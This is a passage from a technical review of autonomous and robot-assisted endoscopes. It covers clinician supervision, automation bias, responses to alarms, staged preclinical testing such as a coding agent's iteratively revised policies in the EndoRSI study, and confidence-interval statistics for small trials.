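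Nobody knows whether the predictor helped, because Robertshaw and colleagues did no comparable runs with retraction switched off. The robot retracted the guidewire in the new anatomy, but four of the ten runs there failed, all with substantial friction between the device and the model. Across both anatomies, the device took a wrong turn into the left jugular vein once and got stuck five times, in the right jugular vein, at the base of the sinus or in small side branches. Robertshaw and colleagues caution that retraction could prolong the procedure, cause repeated contact with the vessel wall or interrupt a run that would have recovered by itself.

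The general design would suit an endoscope. It gives a warning when the signal crosses a low threshold and moves the robot when the signal stays above a higher one. The main type of failure is also relevant because a colonoscope is another flexible device that friction can hold back while the motors keep pushing.

The detection rates transfer much less well to endoscopy. X-ray tracking locates the guidewire from outside the body, whereas many endoscope robots have only their own camera, so the policy and the predictor would both rely on it. Unlike the colon, the plastic veins didn't stretch or move. And pulling back a 1 mm wire is very different from pulling back a 13 mm colonoscope with a bent tip and a loop in its shaft.

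### Does a supervising clinician make the robot safe?

The usual answer to gaps in the automatic safeguards is that a supervising clinician can take over. Manfredi and colleagues argue that supervision isn't a sufficient safeguard by itself, because the clinician must recognise the failure, still have the skill to deal with it, and have enough time to do so.

*Eye movement patterns associated with colorectal adenoma detection* gives an estimate of 100 to 400 milliseconds for a person to perceive what is in front of them. The clinician then has to understand the problem, decide to intervene and press a button. If all of this takes one second, a scope moving at ACRS's speed travels 6.5 mm.

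Waiting for an alarm slows the clinician's response. Huang and colleagues' monitor took an average of 0.98 seconds to detect a failure, so the scope would travel about 13 mm, its own width, before the clinician stopped it. Detection time varied widely. The monitor detected artificial blood on the image in 0.07 seconds but took 3.4 seconds when an object started in an unusual position.

Some failures happen too fast for any supervisor to stop. The next section describes robot lunges that began after a median of 0.15 seconds. Only automatic limits on force and speed can protect the patient from such movements. A clinician is more useful against slow failures, such as a growing loop or a robot that keeps returning to the same fold.

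Even then, the clinician has to pay attention. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) notes that a person who decides when to intervene must watch continuously and predict what the robot will do next. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), a study of people supervising a mobile robot, novices relied on obvious signs such as the robot stalling or nearing an obstacle. In the colon, a stall may mean that the shaft is already stretching the bowel.

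#### Automation bias and loss of attention

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* studied it in Barrett's oesophagus, which can lead to cancer, and reports that examiners wrongly changed their decisions to match an incorrect AI indication at a rate of 16.4%. The examiners were judging images, and nobody has shown that the rate is similar for people supervising a moving endoscope. But a supervisor who trusts the robot could make the same kind of mistake, for instance by assuming that the robot is correct to keep pushing.

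Agler lists loss of situational awareness as a separate risk, because people who interact less with a device may know less about its state and the patient's. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) cites a related experiment in which people's eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when software marked polyps for them. They may have searched less thoroughly, or just more efficiently.

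#### Loss of skill

The evidence on whether endoscopists lose skill after working with AI is mixed. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists. When they worked without AI, they found at least one adenoma, a polyp that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before their hospitals introduced AI and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study wasn't randomised, so differences between the patients in the two periods could explain some of the fall.

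Pedersen and colleagues found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 29.7% of colonoscopies before they used AI and in 30.0% after it was taken away. But some less experienced endoscopists did few procedures in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest change.

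Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Polish endoscopists were still using AI in their other procedures, while the Norwegians had stopped. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. Even a temporary loss would be a problem for a hospital with an autonomous endoscope, because its clinicians would have to take over while they were still relying on the robot every day.

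Both studies measured how well endoscopists find polyps, and steering skill may deteriorate differently. Getting a scope out of a loop is a manual skill that needs practice. If a robot completed 86% of insertions by itself, as ACRS did in its phantom, endoscopists would steer by hand in only one case in seven. These would tend to be the hardest cases, and the robot might already have formed a loop by the time the endoscopist took over.

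### Sharing control to keep the clinician involved

Sharing control might avoid some of these problems, because a clinician who is partly steering has a reason to keep watching. The best-documented example is the system in *AI co-pilot bronchoscope robot* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The doctor chooses a general direction (left, right, up, down or forward), and a neural network calculates exactly how the scope must bend to follow it while keeping the tip centred in the airway.

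The network learned in a virtual lung, where a program with access to the airway's exact shape supplied the correct movements. The training used DAgger, so it also covered recovery from the network's own mistakes. The network completed about 93% of 60 routes through another virtual lung.

In a live pig, a doctor with limited experience steered the robot with the co-pilot, and an expert with more than 20 years of experience steered the same robot without it. Over eight trials, the airway's centre was on average 11.4 pixels from the centre of the image for the less experienced doctor and 16.3 pixels for the expert. The less experienced doctor also changed the controls less often and reported a lower workload.

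These results show that the co-pilot can help a less experienced doctor keep the scope centred, but not how much it helped, because the same doctor didn't repeat the pig trials without it. Each group had only one person, so the difference could also partly reflect how quickly each person got used to the robot's controls.

The lower workload leaves the doctor free to look at the airway, but a doctor with less to do may also stop concentrating. Zhang and colleagues didn't introduce a fault to see whether the doctor would notice and correct it, which would test engagement more directly than the centring error does.

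Later systems differ in how much work they leave to the human. *Artificial intelligence-assisted bronchoscopy for the diagnosis and treatment of pulmonary diseases* describes an arm from Shanghai that clamps onto a disposable bronchoscope and advances, rotates and bends it under AI control. In *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, a robot moved the camera while a surgeon operated. An expert never had to correct the view, and the camera ran without human help 90.8% of the time, although someone had to wipe the lens. A surgeon with five years of experience had to intervene four times, and the camera ran without help 76.6% of the time.

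Shared control suits the surgical camera because the surgeon operates from the same picture and will notice at once if it is wrong. A clinician supervising a colonoscope's insertion may have no other task that depends on the image. Asking the clinician to choose the direction at each bend would give them such a task, but the robot would then save less labour.

### What the robot should do after an alarm

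The robot has to be in a safe state while the clinician takes over. Manfredi and colleagues list manual takeover as the fallback when robotic navigation fails, but the robot still needs to do something in the seconds before the clinician has control. Each of its four main options can injure the patient in some situations.

Stopping prevents the motors from adding more force, but it doesn't remove the pull of an existing loop or clear a blocked airway.

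Relaxing the tip means letting the bending cables go slack so the tip can straighten. This reduces sideways pressure on the wall and makes withdrawal safer. But if the tip is hooked behind a fold, it can spring free and scrape the wall, or the tension stored in the shaft can push it forward.

Withdrawing the endoscope often restores the view and can reduce a loop, but it needs the same checks on the tip and tools as when a learned controller backs away from the wall.

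Returning to manual control allows for human judgement only if someone competent is present and the robot releases the shaft. Motors that lock when the power fails would stop the clinician from moving the shaft by hand.

The table lists a suggested sequence for each situation. These sequences follow from the mechanics of the endoscope, and no trial has compared them with alternatives.

| Situation | First response | Next step | Main thing to avoid |
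|---|---|---|---|
| Lens covered, force normal | Stop | Wash the lens, then retreat a short distance if needed | Continuing with the last command |
| Tip pressed against the wall | Stop pushing | Relax the tip slowly, then retreat with a force limit | Holding the tip bent against the wall |
| Loop in the shaft | Stop pushing | Clinician withdraws the scope while twisting it | Leaving the shaft locked under tension |
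| Tool out or clamp gripping | Stop | Retract the tool or release the clamp, confirm it, then withdraw | Withdrawing first |
| Low oxygen during bronchoscopy | Alert the clinician immediately | Make any tool safe, relax the tip and withdraw | Waiting in place |
| Computer or power failure | Cut power to the motors | Release the drive so the clinician can move the scope by hand | Brakes that nobody can release |

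The robot may not have enough information to choose the right row, since a camera can't distinguish a loop from a tight bend further back. When the cause is unclear, a brief stop is usually the best first step because it gives the clinician time to respond.

The current image may show nothing useful, so the screen should also display how much of the shaft is inside the patient, how far the tip is bent, whether a tool is extended, and what the robot was trying to do when the alarm sounded. Without this information, the clinician's first movement could be as dangerous as the one the monitor stopped.

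## How policies are tested before use in patients

Developers can test an autonomous endoscope in six stages: on recorded data, in simulation, in a phantom, in excised tissue, in a living animal and in people under close supervision. Failing an early stage is a good reason to stop, but a policy that passes has only been shown to handle the conditions that stage includes.

| Stage | What it adds | What it still leaves out |
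|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Real images, with the expert's command for each | The effect of the policy's own movements on later images |
| Simulation | A closed loop, in as many virtual organs as developers can build | Real friction, slack, fluid and tissue damage |
| Phantom | Real motors, cables, cameras and delays | Wet, fragile tissue |
| Excised tissue | Real surfaces and mucus, and a wall that developers can inspect for damage | Contractions, blood flow and usually breathing |
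| Living animal | Breathing, bleeding and injuries that develop later | Human anatomy and disease |
| Supervised human study | The patients and staff who would use the robot | Injuries too rare to appear in a small group |

### Recorded data

Developers show images from an expert's run to the policy and measure how far its commands are from the expert's. The test is quick and can't hurt anyone, so it is a good way to discard weak designs. In *EndoRSI*, Ng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, develop policies for a motorised endoscope. When tested this way on recordings reserved for comparing designs, the agent's first design made larger errors than a standard network, so the agent replaced it.

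A small error on the same recordings can be misleading. A program that ignored the image and repeated the expert's previous command made smaller errors than the policies that used the image. Experts usually change their steering gradually, so their last command is a good guess at the next one. But the program needs an expert to supply that command, so it can't steer by itself.

Requiring that the policy never move forward when the lens is against the wall or the lumen is out of view would be a better pass mark than average error. This can be tested on a collection of images showing those situations. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, set pass marks for specific errors before their robot removed the appendix from live rabbits. On recordings it had not seen, the policy had to detect every moment at which the surgeon closed the instrument's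 jaws. Its rate of wrongly switching on the cutting current had to be at most 5%, and was 1.9%.

### Simulation

In simulation, a policy's actions affect what it encounters next, so its mistakes can build up as they would in a patient. Yee and colleagues compared 31 designs in a simulated rabbit abdomen, running each one 16 times. They counted a violation when an instrument's shaft strayed more than 10 mm from the point where it entered the body. This happened when the policy pushed hard on tissue or drove the instrument into the floor.

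One comparison varied how many layers of a pretrained image network were retrained for the task. Policies with more retrained layers matched the surgeon's recorded commands better but broke the safety limit more often.

| Blocks of layers retrained | Error on recorded data | Runs with a violation | Runs that safely reached and gripped the tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.152 | 6% | 44% |
| 1 | 0.148 | 19% | 81% |
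| 2 | 0.146 | 19% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.143 | 56% | 38% |
| 4 | 0.142 | 69% | 31% |

Yee and colleagues chose the design with one retrained block because it safely reached and gripped the tissue most often, although other designs had fewer violations. They also found that correcting the recordings for each sensor's delay slightly increased the error on recorded data, from 0.138 to 0.148. But with the correction, the policy lifted the appendix in 81% of simulated runs, compared with 19% without it.

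A simulation can also test a policy in organs of many shapes. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Deep Reinforcement Learning With Edge‐Contour‐Depth Fusion for Autonomous Wireless Capsule Endoscopy*, trained a policy to steer a magnetic capsule around the stomach and image as much of the lining as possible. In the virtual stomach used for training, the capsule covered 96.7% of the surface. In seven others, built from different patients' CT scans, it averaged 58.5%. In one run it got stuck in a small area and had covered only 24% after almost two minutes.

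The researchers then gave the policy the positions of two landmarks at opposite ends of the stomach and trained it to travel between them. Average coverage rose to 97.3% across all eight stomachs, and each run took less than 50 seconds. Testing only in the training stomach would have given them little reason to make this change, because the original policy already did well there.

A policy should move on to a physical robot only if it completes the task safely in virtual organs it never trained in, across a wide range of friction, stiffness, delay and image quality. The range has to be wide because developers rarely know the right values. Wu and colleagues, for instance, represented the stomach's contractions by varying the friction of its wall.

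A robot can perform better or worse in physical tests than in simulation, a difference engineers call the simulation-to-reality gap. The design Yee and colleagues chose had violations in 19% of simulated runs but none in about 18 minutes of operation on a rabbit cadaver. Simulation is therefore better for rejecting bad designs than for estimating how often a robot will injure someone.

### Phantoms

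A phantom test is often the first time the policy drives real motors. In *EndoRSI*, phantom testing exposed a dangerous strategy that the recorded data had supported.

The robot had to pass the tip of a 6 mm endoscope through a 10 mm hole in white silicone. It started 5 cm away, with the hole visible but off-centre. The researchers had no recordings of this task, but they had 100 of an endoscope aiming at targets in an excised pig stomach and 100 of another endoscope moving through a colon phantom. They suggested combining the two skills, first lining up with the hole and then advancing.

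The coding agent checked this idea against the recordings. In the colon phantom, the endoscope moved forward mainly when it was bending very little. The average forward command was 16.7 motor units in the quarter of images with the least bending and below 0.6 in the rest. The agent also checked whether bending followed the position of the dark lumen, as in visual servoing, but dropped that idea because the lumen's position explained almost none of the bending.

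The agent then wrote a simple rule under which the aiming policy would control the bending and the robot would advance at 16.7 units after four predictions in a row with little bending. When the agent replayed the recordings, the rule switched on forward motion more often when the aiming error was small, as intended.

On the robot, the rule failed in all 16 attempts, and a person had to press the emergency stop every time. The forward command typically jumped by its full 16.7 units in a single step, and the first such jump came after a median of 0.15 seconds. If the rule checked one prediction per 0.05-second motor cycle, that is the earliest it could have counted four, so the robot usually lunged as soon as the rule allowed, even though the hole was off-centre at the start of every attempt.

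In the recordings, an endoscope that was bent only slightly was probably already lined up, but at the start of these attempts, slight bending didn't indicate alignment. The rule also couldn't stop the robot when the tip touched the silicone. Neither problem appeared in the replay, because the recorded images didn't change in response to the rule's commands.

#### Four generations of policy

After these failures, the researchers asked the agent for a single policy that could steer, advance and stop. The agent built one from a general vision-language model and a smaller network that outputs eight commands at a time, then revised it three times using the results of physical runs. The agent worked only between experiments and had no access to the camera or motors during a run. People authorised every run, held the emergency stop and judged the outcome.

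The robot's control software now also has a fixed limit of 2 units per cycle on increases in the forward command. A rise to 16.7 units would take more than 0.4 seconds.

| Policy | Main changes | Successes | Emergency stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line up, then advance | Rule based on the recordings | 0 of 16 | 16 |
| Generation 1 | Single policy trained on the two earlier skills | 2 of 21 | 5 |
| Generation 2 | Imitated the two successes; new instruction and motor settings | 8 of 21 | 0 |
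| Generation 3 | Also learned from failures; new instruction | 14 of 21 | 0 |
| Generation 4 | More successes and failures; new instruction | 17 of 21 | 0 |

To learn from a failed run, the agent kept the recorded steering but set the forward command to zero during the last 35% of the run and whenever the robot had pushed forward while bending strongly. This taught the policy when to stop pushing, but not where to steer instead.

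#### Why the effect of failures is unclear

For comparison, the researchers developed another series of policies that learned only from its own successes. It levelled off at 3 of 21, while Generation 4 reached 17. The two series also differed in several other ways, so the gap may not be due to learning from failures alone.

The comparison series kept its original instruction and motor settings, whereas the main series received a new instruction in every generation and new motor settings in Generation 2. The comparison series also had fewer successes to learn from. Its first three versions succeeded 1, 3 and 3 times, compared with 2, 8 and 14 for the first three generations of the main series. The main series had already improved from 2 to 8 successes before it used any failures.

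A later test in pig windpipes isolated the effect of the motor settings. Using Generation 4's settings raised the final success-only policy from 4 to 7 successes in 21 attempts, while Generation 4 achieved 16. All three conditions used the same instruction, so the gap between 7 and 16 must come mostly from what the policies had learned or from chance. However, Generation 4 had learned not only from failures but also from more successes than the success-only policy had.

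Training on failures may have helped, since about two-thirds of the new training examples for Generation 3 came from failed runs and success rose from 8 to 14. To isolate the effect, the researchers could train two copies of Generation 2, one on its successes alone and the other on the same successes plus its failures, then test both with identical instructions and settings.

#### Testing the finished policy

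Ng and colleagues stopped changing Generation 4 and tested it 21 times under each of three new conditions. It succeeded 13 times with the endoscope's light switched off, 13 times with a 7 mm hole beside an imitation tumour, and 15 times with a thinner endoscope. These tests are useful, but the room lights stayed on during the first, so it was milder than a light failure inside the body, where a colonoscope has no other light source.

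Four failures in 21 attempts to pass through a clean, motionless hole would be too many for a robot about to enter a patient. An attempt counted as a success if the tip passed through the hole, and the study reports no contact forces, so a run that scraped hard against the rim would still count. Before a policy is tested on tissue, it should pass through phantoms of several unfamiliar shapes without a lunge or a sustained push, as confirmed by force sensors behind the phantom's wall.

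### Excised tissue

Ng and colleagues next had Generation 4 drive the endoscope from one end of a pig's windpipe to the other. They tested it in three windpipes, then in three new ones where two human operators also drove the endoscope. One operator had more than 100 hours of practice with robotic endoscopes, and the other was a novice who had only seen a demonstration and an introduction to the set-up.

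| Policy or operator | First three windpipes | Three new windpipes |
|---|---|---|
| Visual servoing | 9 of 21 | 2 of 21 |
| Generation 1 | 9 of 21 | 5 of 21 |
| Success-only policy | 11 of 21 | 4 of 21 |
| Success-only policy with Generation 4's settings | Not tested | 7 of 21 |
| Generation 4 | 21 of 21 | 16 of 21 |
| Experienced operator | Not tested | 21 of 21 |
| Novice operator | Not tested | 21 of 21 |

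Generation 4 had a perfect score in the first three windpipes but not in the new ones. Every policy did worse in the new windpipes, which suggests that these were harder to get through. The order of the tests may also have mattered, because Generation 4 completed all seven attempts in each of the first three windpipes before any other policy began, so it always had the freshest tissue. In the new windpipes, the researchers alternated between policies and operators.

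Both people who operated the same robot succeeded every time, so the hardware was capable of the task and the policy caused the five failures. The task was also fairly forgiving. Ng and colleagues note that the windpipes narrowed towards the far opening, which may have guided a slightly misaligned tip into place.

#### The capsule in a pig's stomach

Wu and colleagues tested their capsule in an excised pig stomach inflated with air. They attached 12 markers made of stomach tissue to the lining, and the camera captured 12, 10, 11, 9 and 11 of them in five scans. The paper reports average coverage of 87%, although these counts average 88%. A scan took about 140 seconds, compared with 298 seconds for a trained person using a joystick to reach similar coverage.

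Coverage in the physical test was about ten percentage points lower than the 97.3% in simulation, and the scan took nearly three times as long. But coverage was measured differently. The simulation counted the share of thousands of surface points that came within the camera's range and view. The physical test used only 12 markers, each worth 8.3 percentage points, so a capsule could capture all of them and still miss much of the lining between them.

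The physical test was also easier because the researchers had trained the policy on a scan of the same stomach. In the simulated tests, seven of the eight stomachs were new to the policy. The gap might therefore be larger in a stomach that the policy hadn't been trained on.

Wu and colleagues calculated a path in simulation and used a separate controller to keep the physical capsule on it. They judged it infeasible for the learned policy to steer the capsule directly, because the policy tolerates less than 5% noise in its inputs and the real motors respond late. The result is good evidence for that combination, but it doesn't show how the policy would react to an unexpected view. The capsule also trailed a thin cable, which the researchers acknowledge steadied it. A wireless capsule would tumble more.

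Unlike at any later stage, developers can cut excised tissue open after each run and look for tears and bruises. Before a policy moves on to animals, it is reasonable to require that it succeed at least as often as people driving the same robot through the same specimens, and cause no more damage. Generation 4 does not meet the success requirement, with five fewer successes than human operators per 21 attempts.

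### Living animals

Testing on animals is hard to justify until the policy has stopped making mistakes that cheaper tests can find.

A policy can succeed in an animal test while relying heavily on human help, as in Yee and colleagues' rabbit study. The researchers attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations in four live rabbits. A policy trained on these recordings then controlled two robot arms in tests on four other rabbits. In each test, the surgeon placed the instruments, handed over control and pressed a key to tell the policy which phase of the operation came next. The surgeon could take back control at any time.

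The robot completed three of the four operations, including the cut with electric current. In those three rabbits, the policy controlled the robot for 15 to 34 seconds. The shafts stayed within 0.84 mm of their entry points, and the robot would have stopped at 5 mm. All four rabbits survived the week of observation with no visible abnormality.

In the fourth rabbit, the surgeon handed over the left arm in an awkward position, and a joint-limit safeguard stopped the arm before the policy could act. The surgeon finished the operation by hand. Yee and colleagues correctly attribute the failure to the controller rather than the policy, but the distinction wouldn't matter much to a patient. The policy succeeded in all three rabbits in which it took control, and the whole system succeeded in three out of four. A report should give both figures, because hand-overs will also happen in a hospital.

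The surgeon also helped by pressing keys to indicate the phase. The researchers had trained a network to recognise the phase from the camera image, but in the live rabbits it agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time. A count of takeovers would not include this help. The study also used rigid instruments, so it provides little evidence about flexible endoscopes.

Two studies of learned bronchoscopy come closer to autonomous endoscopy. The camera-only system from Shanghai reached all seven of its targets in a live pig. The preprint *A Dual‑Agent Learning Framework Enables Level 3+ Autonomous Robotic Bronchoscopy* describes tests in live dogs and in excised lungs that a ventilator kept moving. One part of the software chooses the next point to aim for, and another steers towards it, without a planned route or external tracking. The abstract claims that the system is feasible, reporting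 consistent navigation during rapid breathing with no human input. It doesn't report the number of dogs, the success rate or any injuries, so readers can't judge the system's reliability from it.

Ventilating an excised lung is a good intermediate step because developers can vary the breathing rate and repeat the same route many times. Live animals are still needed to test for bleeding and delayed injury. But the bowel of a healthy young pig differs from that of an older patient with diverticula or surgical scars, so good results in pigs don't show that the policy is safe for the patients most at risk. A first human study would be easier to justify if the final version of the policy had worked in several animals with no unplanned takeovers, and if later examination had found no more damage than after manual endoscopy by clinicians.

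### Supervised human studies

The magnetic endoscope shows how a robot can progress from the laboratory to patients. The University of Leeds' *Using robotic assistance to make colonoscopy kinder and easier* (2020) describes the three ways of controlling it:

| Mode | What the operator does | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Moves the robot arm with a joystick | Follows the joystick |
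| Intelligent teleoperation | Chooses where the tip should go | Works out how the arm must move the outer magnet |
| Semi-autonomous navigation | Watches and can override | Finds the way from the camera image and moves the tip |

In the laboratory, non-experts succeeded more often when the robot did more of the work. Two people then tried both the robot and an ordinary colonoscope in two anaesthetised pigs. They found the robot easier to use when it gave them more help.

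Landewee, Winters and colleagues later tested the system in two more pigs (*Magnetic flexible endoscope*). They passed the endoscope through the colon and back five times with no visible injury. The software found the centre of the lumen by itself and lined up the tip for biopsies, which were the endoscope's most autonomous functions in a living animal.

The first human trial, which Keith Obstein and colleagues published in 2025, was more cautious. According to the registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2023), it took place over two days in October 2023 and enrolled five patients. Each had an ordinary colonoscopy, then a second examination with the magnetic endoscope. The trial excluded people with a previous failed colonoscopy, severe diverticulosis, a narrowed or inflamed bowel, or past radiotherapy to the abdomen. These exclusions are sensible for a first trial, but they leave out many of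 the people whose bowels are hardest to navigate or easiest to perforate.

Obstein told Discoveries in Medicine, a Vanderbilt publication, that the patients were awake and tolerated the examination very well, and that none had a perforation, bleeding or injury to the colon wall. The trial's main measure was how many times the endoscope reached the caecum within 40 minutes, but this account doesn't include that number.

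Obstein describes a system that autonomously locates the tip and calculates how the robot arm should move to carry out the doctor's command, which corresponds to intelligent teleoperation. Clendening calls the control used in the human studies "assistive autonomy". Neither reports that the robot followed the lumen by itself in a patient, so the trial supports the safety of the magnetic mechanism more than that of autonomous steering. Obstein's team has also planned a trial in six patients with inflammatory bowel disease, which Syfrah lists as not yet recruiting.

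MedTech Dive reports that the larger study of the Triton robot followed 50 adults at one centre in Poland for 14 days and found no adverse events. The article doesn't mention learned steering, so the study doesn't settle the question either. Manfredi and colleagues describe research on robotic and semi-autonomous colonoscopy as mostly engineering work, preclinical tests and fairly small early clinical series. They treat it as evidence that the technology can work, but not that it benefits patients.

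A human study of a learned policy could proceed in steps. At first, a clinician would steer while the policy computed commands that the robot didn't carry out. This would show how the policy responds to images from real patients at no extra risk, but, like a test on recorded data, it couldn't show what would happen if the robot carried out the commands. The policy could next steer through short, straight sections, and later through the bends, with a clinician ready to take over. The researchers should decide in advance which events will pause the study, including even a single unexplained lunge.

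### A sound test protocol

The same protocol can serve for phantoms, excised tissue and animals, with human studies adding stricter limits. It has five main requirements.

Before the first scored run, the developers freeze the policy and everything else that affects its behaviour: motor settings, speed limits, filters, alarm thresholds and any written instruction. In *EndoRSI*, changing the settings alone raised one policy from 4 successes to 7. If the developers change anything during the test, they restart the count.

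A policy must be tested on anatomy it has not seen, so no image, scan or recording from the test organs may be used in training or to help the developers choose between designs. This rules out the capsule study's approach of training on a scan of the test stomach. Alternating between the policy and human operators in each specimen prevents either from always getting the fresher tissue.

**Planned stress conditions.** The robot has to face faults that the testers create on purpose, because a short series of ordinary runs may include none. A suitable set for a colonoscope might be:

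| Condition | How to create it | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque dirt on the lens | Smear on imitation stool during a run | Stop, then wash the lens |
| Tip against the wall | Start the run in contact | Relax the tip and retreat gently |
| Loop in the shaft | Use a phantom with a loose, stretchy sigmoid colon | Stop inserting and call the clinician |
| Late images | Delay the video by 100, 200 and 400 ms | Slow down, or stop if the image is too old |
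| Frozen camera | Keep sending the last image | Stop within the set time |
| Breathing | Move the phantom rhythmically | Keep the contact force below the limit |

The testers should also combine some of these, such as a dirty lens and a moving bowel.

A test rig can measure contact force with sensors under the phantom or in its wall. The record should include the peak force as well as the average, how long the peak lasted, and whether the tip or the shaft caused it.

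Testers record every emergency stop, takeover, automatic shutdown and lens wipe in the results, along with its cause. They also record continuous help, such as the surgeon's key presses in the rabbit study. A run that needed unplanned help doesn't count as an unassisted success, even if it ended well. Testers also have to decide in advance which runs count. Ng and colleagues included all 16 emergency stops of the failed rule in their results, but left out two movement checks before the first windpipe tests that also ended in emergency stops.

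Where possible, reviewers who don't know which policy controlled the robot should judge outcomes from video. In EndoRSI, reviewers agreed with the recorded outcome in all 546 filmed runs. But endoscope video can't show whether someone pressed the emergency stop or how hard the shaft was pushing, so the record must also include the robot's logs.

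## What the results of small trials can prove

A well-conducted test of seventy runs can show whether a robot usually or rarely reaches the caecum. The most important question is how often the robot causes a perforation, and seventy runs are far too few to distinguish a rate of one patient in 200 from one in 20,000.

### One expert, one phantom

ACRS is a useful example because Kume and colleagues published enough detail for others to check their conclusions. One endoscopist, who had done more than 10,000 colonoscopies, drove the robot through a training model of the colon 100 times. The researchers trained the two networks on 12 of those insertions. The robot then steered itself through the same model. The model has six layouts, but training and testing both used the simplest.

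The robot reached the caecum by itself in 62 of the 72 runs that the researchers counted, taking 2.9 minutes on average. In each of the other ten, it could not select its next action and a person took over once, usually in the sigmoid colon. Those runs averaged 5.2 minutes.

Five trainees made 25 insertions with the same robot, averaging 3.0 minutes, and Kume and colleagues call the robot's own speed comparable. But their comparison includes all 25 of the trainees' insertions and only the robot's 62 unaided runs. Including its ten assisted runs raises the robot's average to 3.2 minutes.

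They also conclude that the robot handled the scope more like the expert than like the trainees, but its average push of 8.2 newtons was closer to the trainees' 6.1 than to the expert's 5.5. The robot also bent the tip down by an average of 70 degrees, while the expert and the trainees both averaged about 30.

### Which runs to count

The unaided success rate was 71% across all 87 runs and 86% across the 72 runs without gel on the lens.

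The 72 runs show how well the robot steers when its camera view is clear, which is what an engineer comparing two steering networks needs to know. They also give a rough forecast of how ACRS would perform if its lens always stayed clean. A person currently operates the robot's lens washer with a foot switch, but Kume and colleagues plan to automate it.

A hospital needs to know how often an insertion it starts will finish without help, so it should count all 87. A clinician could probably have rescued many of the gel runs by washing the lens, but those runs would then count as assisted.

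Testers can fairly exclude a run that fails for reasons unrelated to the robot, such as a power cut. Gel on the lens doesn't seem to be such a reason, because the expert never needed to wash the lens in the same layout. If the robot and the expert used similar amounts of lubricant, either the robot picked up more or the expert could steer through a smear that made the network fail.

### How much could be chance

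If Kume and colleagues repeated the 72 runs, they would probably get a slightly different number of successes. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with the result. If many teams repeated the experiment and each calculated an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

Kume and colleagues used the Clopper-Pearson method, which gave an interval of 75.9 to 93.1%. A robot with a true success rate of 75.9% would achieve 62 or more successes only 2.5% of the time, and one with a rate of 93.1% would achieve 62 or fewer just as rarely. *CORE-RL* (2026) recommends this method over the simplest formula, which assumes a bell curve and is unreliable near 0 or 100%. For 50 successes in 50 runs, the simple formula gives an interval of zero width, which would mean the robot could never fail.

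The Wilson formula, given in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), also avoids this problem and is easy to calculate:

limits = [p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the observed success rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The table applies the formula to ACRS and two robots from earlier sections.

| Test | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
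| ACRS, gel runs excluded | 62 of 72 | 76 to 92% |
| ACRS, all runs | 62 of 87 | 61 to 80% |
| EndoRSI's Generation 4, phantom | 17 of 21 | 60 to 92% |
| Generation 4, endoscope light off | 13 of 21 | 41 to 79% |
| Shanghai bronchoscope robot, live pig | 7 of 7 | 65 to 100% |

Generation 4 succeeded four fewer times with its light off, but a difference that size could easily be chance. So could the success-only policy's rise from 4 to 7 successes after the motor settings were changed. Reliably distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials of each policy, according to *Physical AI* (2026). In many studies, readers can't check whether there were enough trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) reviewed 113 papers on robot hands, and only 70 of them stated how many trials a success rate was based on.

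A confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error. Excluding the gel runs changed the ACRS result by 15 percentage points, more than the margin of error on either figure. The interval also can't account for the five layouts that nobody tested.

### When no patient is harmed

Surgeons often report a series of operations with no serious complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them that such a series doesn't mean the risk is zero, and recommended a simple rule for estimating how high it could be.

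Suppose each patient has the same independent chance p of an injury. The chance that n patients all escape injury is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. Eypasch and colleagues advise using it for more than 30 patients.

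Neptune Medical (2026) reported no adverse events in CARE 1, its 50-patient study of the clinician-steered Triton robot. By the rule of three, the true rate of adverse events could still be as high as 3/50, or 6%. The exact calculation, which uses a 5% chance of seeing no events, gives 5.8%. Some statisticians, including those at the University of York, use 2.5% instead, which raises the limit to 7.1%. The magnetic endoscope's first trial also had no adverse events, according to Discoveries in Medicine, but it had only five patients, so the exact limit using 5% is 45%.

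A trial of 50 patients would probably have no perforations even if the robot were dangerous. If Triton perforated one patient in 200, more than eight times the pooled human rate, 78% of trials this size would have no perforations. Reaching the caecum in all 50 patients is also weaker evidence than it looks. Endoscopists who succeed 98.3% of the time, as in the Czech programme, would have a 42% chance of 50 successes in a row.

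The 6% limit applies only to patients like those in the trial. The registration, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Robotic Colonoscopy Using the Triton 4.0 System in Adults*, excludes people with a previous failed colonoscopy, known bowel narrowing, inflammatory bowel disease or likely adhesions. Doctors could also exclude patients during the procedure, for instance if the bowel was poorly prepared or the sigmoid colon looked too tight. Neptune's announcement doesn't give the number excluded this way, so the 100% success rate raises the same question as ACRS's 86%.

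### Six thousand procedures without a perforation

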